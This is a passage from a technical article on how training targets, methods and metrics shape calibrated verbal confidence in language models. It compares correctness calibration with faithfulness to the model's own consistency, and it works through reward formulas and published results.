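# Training targets for calibrated verbal uncertainty in language models

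## Stated confidence and the number it is trained to match

When a language model answers a factual question, it can also state how sure it is, using a number such as "80%" or a phrase such as "fairly confident". Researchers call this verbalized confidence, or verbal uncertainty when it is expressed as one minus confidence. Without special training, many models state confidence levels that have little relation to how often they are right. Training can improve this, but every training example needs a confidence figure for the model to learn.

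Suppose someone asks a small model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". The training example will read "Canberra. Confidence: __%", and there are several ways to fill in the blank. Canberra is correct, so the number could be 100. It could be 70, because the model answers Canberra seven times and Sydney three times when asked the same question ten times. It could be 62, the percentage of all questions about capital cities that the model answers correctly. Or it could be 73, which comes from measuring the spread of the ten answers by their entropy (explained below), scaling it to run from 0 to 1, and subtracting it from one. All four numbers are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, so the choice among them determines what the trained model's "70%" means.

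The supervision target is the value that training pushes the stated confidence towards. The training method is the procedure that adjusts the model's weights to move the stated confidence towards that target. The metric scores the stated confidence on new questions after training. These are easy to confuse because the same formula, such as the squared gap between a stated confidence and the outcome, can be both a training reward and a final metric. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) kept the training method fixed and changed the target. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the calibration error was 0.113, 0.205 or 0.316, depending on which of three entropies supplied the target.

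### Sampling, entropy and training

A model computes a score $z_i$ for each candidate next token and turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A language model draws each token at random from probabilities that depend on the temperature $T$. If two candidates have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at $T = 1$, they have 0.69 and 0.31 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.55 and 0.45 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the top candidate approaches 1. Always choosing the top candidate is called greedy decoding. A sample group is a set of $K$ answers that the same model gives to the same question at some temperature above 0. Any target computed from a sample group therefore depends on the temperature, so a paper that omits the temperature doesn't fully specify its target.

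Shannon entropy measures how widely probability spreads over a set of outcomes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, a certain outcome has entropy 0, a 90/10 split has 0.33, an even two-way split has 0.69, and ten equally likely outcomes have 2.30. Dividing by $\log K$, the maximum entropy for $K$ answers, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The seven Canberra and three Sydney answers have an entropy of 0.61, and 0.61/2.30 is 0.27. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.73, which is the 73 above.

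Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make each token of a finished text more probable. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) used the model's own answers as the text, each followed by a phrase such as "with very high confidence". They chose the phrase by sampling 100 answers per question, counting how often each one came up, correcting that share against labelled data and sorting the result into five bins. Supervised fine-tuning is simple and stable, but it gives no credit for a near miss. If the example reads "70%", then "71%" is as wrong as "5%".

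Reinforcement learning does have that notion, because the model writes its own text and a reward grades it. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several responses to one question, and each response's reward $r_i$ counts only in comparison with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Suppose the target is 0.60, the reward is minus the squared distance from it, and four responses state 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The rewards are −0.09, −0.04, 0 and −0.01, and the values of $A_i$ are −1.57, −0.14, 1.00 and 0.71. Training then makes the statements "0.6" and "0.5" more probable and the other two less probable. If all four responses had stated 0.95, every $A_i$ would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question, no matter how good the target was.

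Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce how many numbers training has to change. The original weight matrix stays frozen, and training learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training a rank-16 correction changes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA works with both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. Hager and colleagues used it for the larger of their two main models, which has 8 billion parameters.

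### Four metrics

A model has correctness calibration if a fraction $p$ of the answers it states with confidence $p$ are correct. The model is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident where its confidence is lower. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the same model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

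Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence $\bar p_b$ and the share of right answers $\bar y_b$ in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar p_b - \bar y_b|$$

The Brier score is the mean of $(p_i - y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't require bins. Lower is better for both measures.

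AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Spearman correlation also compares order, by correlating the ranks of two lists. It is more useful when the target is a matter of degree, such as how often the model repeats an answer.

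The next example has four answers, one right and three wrong, and three ways of stating confidence in them. The stated confidence in the right answer is listed first.

| | Stated confidence | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier | AUROC | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Constant | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.50 | undefined |
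| Graded | 0.72, 0.14, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The inflated figures rank the answers perfectly, so anyone who trusts only the top answer will be right. Their Spearman correlation is only 0.77 because the three wrong answers tie with one another. But the figures are terrible probabilities, averaging 95% when the model is right a quarter of the time. The constant is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answer to trust. It scores better than the graded figures on ECE, which is plainly the wrong order, and worse on the Brier score. ECE also depends on the bins. For example, the graded figures would score 0 in one wide bin.

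Partly because of that weakness, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) uses the Brier score as its main metric. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. The baseline for four-option questions is the constant in the table, which scores 0.1875 before rounding. Five of the fifteen models tested did worse.

A result from research mathematics comes close to the inflated row. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its mean forecast on the 87 that survived an audit was 0.617, but it settled only nine, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting one half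 every time. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, and four of the nine successes were among the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 0.75 or more. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, and forecasting whether one will solve a problem is different from rating a finished answer. Still, the forecasts had some value for deciding where to spend computing time, though none as probabilities.

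### A label for each type of question

Training a model to match a confidence figure goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They knew of no earlier model that had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on arithmetic, where its strengths and weaknesses differ so much from people's that imitating human doubt would not help it.

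"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" introduced a suite of 21 arithmetic tasks, each split into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written. The training set covered only addition, subtraction and similar operations such as rounding. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each sub-task by greedy decoding, and the share it got right became the confidence label for all 100 answers. If it got 44 right, all 100 training examples, including those with wrong answers, ended in "Confidence: 44%". Supervised fine-tuning on a pool of about 10,000 such examples trained only the stated confidence and left the answers unchanged.

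The tests came from elsewhere in the suite. "Multi-answer" questions have many right answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), and GPT-3 found them far easier than the training questions, with a median accuracy of 65% against 21%. "Multiply-divide" questions are harder than the training set. Lin and colleagues set the stated numbers against three rivals: the probability GPT-3 gave to the tokens of its answer; the probability that a separately fine-tuned GPT-3 gave to the word "True" after the answer; and a constant, the single figure that did best on the training set. The Brier scores were these:

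| | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.153 |

On Multi-answer the stated numbers win easily, though they still run too low, since the training set had taught the model to expect failure. On Multiply-divide they do no better than a constant and worse than either probability. A version that used five confidence words scored 0.127 there and 0.290 on Multi-answer, so the ranking depends partly on the format. (The words were arbitrary first names, "john", "sam" and so on, which worked very slightly better than "lowest" to "highest".)

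To test whether GPT-3 had merely learned that long numbers are hard, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple regression on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On Multiply-divide, the regression scored 0.177, clearly worse than the confidence words at 0.127 (lower is better). On Multi-answer, the two were almost level, at 0.297 for the regression and 0.290 for the words, although binned calibration error showed a larger gap, at 0.312 and 0.240. These results are decent evidence that the model had learned more than surface difficulty, but most of that evidence comes from one of the two test sets.

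These labels give the model's accuracy on a type of question, so they can be wrong for individual questions. GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications, so the label assigns low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100". The appendix gives a smaller example, a sub-task with two questions, one of which the model gets right. Both answers receive the label 0.5. A model that stated 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score, but training would push it towards 0.5 on both, for a Brier score of 0.25. In practice, as training went on, the fit to the labels kept improving while the Brier score on the training questions levelled off or got worse, and the team stopped training after about 2,700 examples. The scheme also needs an answer key and a sensible way of sorting questions into types, and how to sort them outside arithmetic is unclear.

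It is still unclear how well this training generalizes. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence after training tracked their accuracy. In other domains, it tracked how strongly their answers concentrated on one option. Training a model on whether its answers are right can therefore lead it to report how consistent its answers are when questions differ from the training examples.

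### How well current models state confidence

Leading models in late 2026 range from underconfident to overconfident. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, asked twelve models questions about land change in satellite data and collected a confidence with each answer. On questions that needed only a calculation from the data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stated 0.71 on average and was right 94% of the time. On questions that required a map drawn from the images, Google's Gemini 3 Flash stated 0.91 and was right 66% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was better calibrated on both, stating 0.90 with 94% accuracy on the calculations and 0.84 with 89% on the maps. All twelve models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.85. These results cover one narrow field. On a benchmark of exam questions with images, Choi, Kuai and colleagues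 (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found all eight of their models overconfident, including the older Claude Sonnet 5, which was overconfident by 10 points.

Small models are worse calibrated to begin with. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with ordinary instruction training state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Most experiments on training targets use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so much of the effect they measure may come from correcting this uniformly high confidence. A model like Opus 5.5, which understated its accuracy in the satellite test, does not have this problem. Uniform confidence also makes training with GRPO harder, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of responses.

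### Five sample groups

Targets that come from a sample group can disagree about the same ten answers. The following groups are small enough to score by hand. (Real training sets use more samples where the budget allows, such as the 100 per question in Hager and colleagues.)

| Group | The ten answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital of France is Paris" three times |
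| 2 | Option A six times, option B four times |
| 3 | Option A six times, options B, C, D and E once each |
| 4 | "1912" five times, "1913" five times |
| 5 | "Sydney" ten times, as the capital of Australia |

All the answers in Group 1 are right and mean the same thing, so any uncertainty measured there comes from the wording. In Groups 2 and 3, the same answer leads with six votes, and only the split of the other four differs. The two answers in Group 4 differ by a single digit as text, but they are different years, so they cannot both be right. Groups 2 to 4 don't indicate which answer is right, because a target computed from agreement alone doesn't use that information. Group 5 is a stable error, a wrong answer that the model gives in nearly every sample, so drawing more samples would not reveal it.

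## Should the words track correctness or the model's own consistency?

In Group 5, the model names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten. If it writes "Sydney. Confidence: 100%", the percentage accurately describes its behaviour, because it would almost certainly give the same answer again. But the capital is Canberra, so the percentage misleads anyone who wants to know the right answer. Researchers disagree about what the number should mean, and that determines whether training should reward or punish the model for writing it.

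### Two readings of one percentage

Correctness calibration compares stated confidence with the facts across many answers. A model can give a wrong answer with 90% confidence and still be calibrated at that level if nine in ten such answers are right.

Faithfulness compares stated confidence with the model's own behaviour, and it applies to a single response. *MetaFaith* (2025) splits a response $R$ to a question $Q$ into $N$ assertions. Each assertion $A_n$ has a decisiveness, which is how confident its wording sounds on a scale from 0 to 1, and an intrinsic confidence, which is how sure the model $M$ is of it. The score is one minus the average gap between them:

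$$F_M(Q,R) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}_M(A_n)\right|$$

Researchers usually compute intrinsic confidence from a sample group, either as the share of samples that agree with the assertion or, as in the hedging method of *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), the share that don't contradict it. A short answer with a percentage has only one assertion, and the percentage is its decisiveness. So a model that answers "A" to the Group 2 question scores 1 if it states 60% and 0.6 if it states 100%. Over a whole dataset, researchers average the scores within bands of intrinsic confidence and then across the bands. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) explains that this makes models with different spreads of confidence easier to compare.

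The table shows both readings for the example groups, assuming option A is correct in Group 2. The correctness label is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Intrinsic confidence | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" (Group 1) | 1.0 | 1 |
| "A" (Group 2) | 0.6 | 1 |
| "B" (Group 2) | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Sydney" (Group 5) | 1.0 | 0 |

The two targets differ most for Sydney, where stating 100% is perfectly faithful but the correctness label is 0. A calibrated model could still state high confidence in this answer. Suppose nothing inside the model distinguishes Sydney from the other answers it repeats ten times out of ten, and 90% of those answers are right. Then the best it can do is state 90% for all of them, including Sydney. To state a lower number for Sydney alone, it would need some internal sign that this answer is wrong.

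Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites that paper's results for semantic entropy, a measure of how widely samples spread over different meanings. Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models made self-consistent errors at least as often as smaller ones.

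Althoubi's own experiment suggests that reasoning before answering makes a model's remaining errors more alike. It used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. For each problem, Althoubi computed the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers coincide:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give a particular wrong answer $a$. If A is right, Group 2 has $C = 1$, because all four wrong answers are B, and Group 3 has $C = 0$, because its four wrong answers all differ. Reasoning raised the average of $C$ in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Reasoning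 also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 0.37 to 0.14. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may resemble Group 5.

### What each reading is for

A person deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know how likely it is to be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models for correctness calibration. They mention healthcare and law as fields where a model must communicate its uncertainty as well as be accurate.

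Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the fullest case for faithfulness. They propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Their argument starts from the fact that models are poor at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by staying silent when unsure, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28%. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model answer and hedge. They think faithful hedging is achievable because it depends only on the model's internal state, and the model doesn't have to know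 when that state matches the truth. Faithful hedging doesn't remove errors like Sydney, which they call "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix.

The simulation is a good argument against withholding answers, but it doesn't favour faithfulness over correctness calibration, because a model with correctness calibration can also answer and say "60%". To explain why hedged answers are useful, Yona and colleagues assume that 60% of answers with 60% intrinsic confidence are right. If only 40% were right, the same hedges would be just as faithful but would mislead the user. The benefit to the user therefore depends on both faithfulness and correctness calibration.

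Their argument from feasibility is stronger, although a model's consistency is hard to measure. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) estimated intrinsic confidence in three ways. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was more faithful than the larger QwQ-32B by two of the estimates, but slightly less faithful by the third, which was based on resampling.

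Faithfulness also has the practical advantage of needing no answer key. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training models to be self-consistent, which often requires no external source of truth, and they include calibration among the self-descriptions that should match a model's behaviour. Damani, Puri and Andreas co-wrote both that paper and *Beyond Binary Rewards*, so the two readings don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

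One difficulty with tracking consistency is that it changes during training. If a fixed training set labels a question "I don't know" and the model has since learned the answer, the example trains it to express uncertainty it no longer has. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox. A label that marks an answer as right or wrong doesn't become outdated in this way, because the answer's correctness doesn't depend on how often the model gives it.

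### Rewarding a right-or-wrong label

Damani and colleagues use exactly such a label. Their model reasons about the question, answers it, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer and finishes with a confidence $q$. If $c$ is the correctness label of the answer, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives the model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score. A right answer stated at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% scores −0.01.

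No label in this scheme is ever 0.7, yet the model can learn to state 70%. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, given everything about the question and the answer that the model can make use of. The expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The stated confidence affects only $(q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. The expected value of $c$ is $p$, so the whole expected reward is

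$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 50% earns 0.45, and stating 100% earns 0.40.

The formula also shows why the reward needs its first term. If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, an honest model's expected penalty would be $p(1-p)$, which is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so the model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

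Replacing the Brier score with logarithmic loss, the other common proper scoring rule, would bring this problem back. An honest model's expected reward would be $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ this is −0.19, less than the 0 it would get for a nonsense answer with 0% confidence. Increasing the reward for right answers helps only partly, because for any finite reward, a worse answer still scores higher at some low values of $p$. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule avoids the problem if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

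They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to judge answers from the model trained with the correctness reward.

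| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) but lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE rose only to 0.09, while asking the correctness-only model for an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also did best on the other datasets, but its ECE there was still large, at 0.21. Its confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question correctly added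 up to about 1 on HotpotQA, but to more than 1 on the other datasets.

The model trained only for correctness could already partly rank its answers by how likely they were to be right. On HotpotQA, the average probability it gave to its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, but a very poor ECE of 0.36. On that dataset, at least, RLCR's reward mostly corrected the scale of the model's confidence.

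When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the results were more mixed. RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, but the classifier was better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR closed that gap but cut accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tested a reward of $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. Since $1-(1-q)^2 = 2q-q^2$, this is the RLCR reward written differently. After training, their model's ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

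In a comparison on five sets of factual questions, Guo and colleagues' model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.036. Temperature scaling, which softens the original model's confidences after the fact, reached 0.166 at best. Two kinds of supervised fine-tuning reached 0.204 and 0.226 and lost two to three points of accuracy. Both used different labels and a different training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training target. Guo and colleagues also had the model search for documents when its confidence was low. It then got 41.6% of questions exactly right while searching for about half of them, compared with 28.4% for a baseline that always searched.

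They studied the model's internal states and found that confidence training barely changed the representations. They conclude that the training sharpened a signal the model already had. This fits the limit that Yona and colleagues describe. In training, RLCR does lower confidence in "Sydney", because each such response earns $-q^2$, so responses that state less confidence earn more. On a new question, the model can state appropriately low confidence in a stable error only if its internal state distinguishes that error from correct answers.

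### Can one response reveal the right uncertainty?

Shi and colleagues argue that training on single responses can adjust how a model words its uncertainty, or the general level it states, but cannot determine whether the model's answers to a question are concentrated or dispersed. For that, they hold, the target has to come from a sample group. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The right uncertainty for a question depends on the model's whole distribution over possible responses.
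2. A method that trains on single responses observes only the question, one response and the confidence stated with it.
3. Very different distributions can produce the same response. Suppose the model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03 in one case, and 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 in another. In both cases it might answer "A".
4. The right uncertainty differs between the two cases. Entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.31 for the concentrated distribution and 0.99 for the flat one.
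5. A training signal computed from a single response would be identical in both cases, so it cannot identify the right uncertainty.

The opening premise assumes that the words should track consistency. Shi and colleagues say that they align the words with the model's behaviour, and that a model can be "stable but wrong". The distribution alone doesn't determine which words would be calibrated to correctness, because A could be the wrong option in both cases. Their choice also affects how to read their scores. On MATH-500, their trained model has a Brier score of 0.020, but only 74% of the answers in its most confident group are right. These results could not both be true if the Brier score compared confidence with right and wrong answers, so it must measure distance from the target computed from the sample group.

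One response isn't enough to determine the right confidence for one question, but training doesn't have to solve each question separately. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions that look alike to it, once each, and gets 700 right. The total Brier penalty for stating $q$ on all of them is $700(1-q)^2 + 300q^2$, which is smallest at $q = 0.7$. The model therefore learns to state 70%, even though each label is 0 or 1 and no question has a second sample. In general, the function that minimises the average squared error is the conditional probability of being right, given the information the function can use.

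The same reasoning works for consistency. If we draw one extra response to each question and label the original answer 1 when the two agree and 0 when they don't, the expected label for the answer "A" is 0.90 under the concentrated distribution and 0.30 under the flat one. A model trained with a squared penalty would learn those values, provided it can tell the two kinds of question apart. So the argument of Shi and colleagues shows that single labels are noisy, but it doesn't rule out recovering the right uncertainty by training on many of them.

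A correctness label for a single answer is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of being right. If that chance is 0.7, one label has a standard deviation of 0.46, and the average of ten has a standard deviation of 0.14. Training on group averages should therefore take fewer questions to teach the same thing. Damani and colleagues showed that labels for single answers can work in practice, but they didn't test the extreme case of one response per question, because they sampled 32 responses to each question for GRPO.

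However, the reply holds only if the loss applies a proper scoring rule to the stated number itself. Suppose supervised fine-tuning uses texts that end in "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time learns to write "100%" with probability 0.7 and "0%" with probability 0.3. It never learns to write "70%", and under greedy decoding it always writes "100%". A loss based on the absolute distance between stated confidence and correctness also favors extreme numbers. If the model is right with probability $p$ and states confidence $q$, the expected distance is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$, which is smallest at $q = 1$ whenever $p$ is above 0.5.

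Averaging over a group also changes what the target measures. If A is right in Group 2, the group's accuracy is 0.6, and every response gets that label, including the four that answer "B". In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) therefore ask the model for its confidence twice, before it starts reasoning and after it has answered. At first the model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, so the group's accuracy is the right target. Once it has answered, it can judge that particular answer, so the target is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. With the same training setup for every method, their 7-billion-parameter model's ECE on mathematics was 52.5% lower than the best single-confidence method's. When they varied which target went with which position, the matched pairing reduced calibration error on every dataset outside the training domain.

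*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) instead blends the two labels into a single target:

$$t = \lambda \cdot \text{(group accuracy)} + (1-\lambda)\, c$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the responses in Group 2 that answer "A" get a target of 0.8 and those that answer "B" get 0.3. This reduces the noise, but a model that could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would be trained to understate the difference.

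### When consistency and accuracy agree

Whether the words track correctness or consistency matters much less if the share of a model's samples that give an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found this match in many models straight out of pretraining.

Their definition starts with a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question and a response and returns one of $K$ classes of answer. For most mathematics answers, $B$ extracts the final result. For other answers, a second language model reduces each response to a short standard form. All ten responses in Group 1 fall into the class "Paris". The probability of class $k$ for a question $x$ is the total probability of all the texts $z$ that $B$ places in it:

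$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p_\theta(z \mid x)$$

The model's semantic confidence is the largest of these probabilities. A model has semantic calibration if, among questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, the most common meaning is right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. If such a model states its semantic confidence along with its most common answer, the statement is faithful and also has correctness calibration. Stable errors can still occur, but among questions where semantic confidence is 98%, only 2% of the most common answers are wrong. The definition covers only the most common meaning, so it gives no guarantee about "B" in Group 2.

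Semantic calibration is a surprising result of next-token training, which makes no reference to the meaning of a whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the training loss. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by moving probability away from the top meaning on all of those questions. If we count only whether the top meaning is correct, lowering confidence to 60% would reduce the loss per question from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining has already made any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

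A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, it has to change the probabilities of openings such as "It's" and "The capital". The right changes depend on how likely each opening is to end in "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment is easy given these likelihoods, because it takes only a small additional computation. They predict that a base model will have semantic calibration when it can estimate, before writing anything, how its answers will be distributed over the classes. It doesn't have to identify the correct class. The equivalence between calibration and loss has a full proof, but the complete chain of reasoning behind the prediction is a conjecture.

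To test it, they trained small adapters (LoRA with rank 8) on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter had to predict the model's distribution over final answers to school mathematics problems directly from the question, without the step-by-step reasoning the model might normally use. The models whose adapters came closest to the model's actual distribution also had the lowest calibration error. The test needs no answer key, so a developer could use it to guess whether a model's consistency is a fair guide to its accuracy.

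The broader experiments included more than 650 evaluations of models with up to 72 billion parameters, using two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

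The type of tuning seems to matter, though the evidence here comes from only one family of models. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with further training by direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The preference-trained version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss of pretraining and preference training doesn't.

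Chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, also made models poorly calibrated on the mathematics datasets, even base models, but there they were usually underconfident. For example, a model might reach the right answer in five samples out of ten and a different wrong answer in each of the other five. Its most common answer is right, but its semantic confidence is only 50%. On questions like these, a model that faithfully reported its consistency would be underconfident.

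### Targets taken from a post-trained model

Most models in use are instruction-tuned, and many reason before answering. A target computed from their samples measures consistency, which Nakkiran and colleagues often found to differ from accuracy under these conditions. For their main experiments, Shi and colleagues drew 20 responses per question from an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.7, and had it reason first on two of their three benchmarks. A temperature below 1 concentrates the answers further. A model trained on such targets can learn to describe its own sampling well, but there is no general reason to expect it to be right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

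No fixed correction would solve this, because the direction of the error varies. With chain-of-thought, the instruction-tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition mathematics. Althoubi found a sharper reversal in a related signal, the log-probability of the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, higher log-probability went with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Labelled examples can correct the scale, but they should come from the same model, prompt and temperature as the samples.

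One could also sample from the base model, where the share of samples giving each answer is a more trustworthy measure of confidence. Yona and colleagues note that the base model often gives the best picture of what a model knows and that post-training tends to make that picture less accurate. But if the base model says "1912" in 60% of its samples and the post-trained model says it in 95%, a stated confidence of 60% is unfaithful to the model that is answering. The 60% would be more useful to the reader only if post-training had made the model more consistent without making it more accurate on such questions, and checking that requires an answer key.

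## Answer frequency as a target

The simplest way to turn a sample group into a target is to count how often the model gives each answer. Researchers usually call this self-consistency, but they use the name for three different quantities, one of which can be computed only if the correct answer to every question is known.

### Three quantities with one name

Let $a_1, \dots, a_K$ be the final answers in a sample group. The frequency of a particular answer $a$ is

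$$f(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

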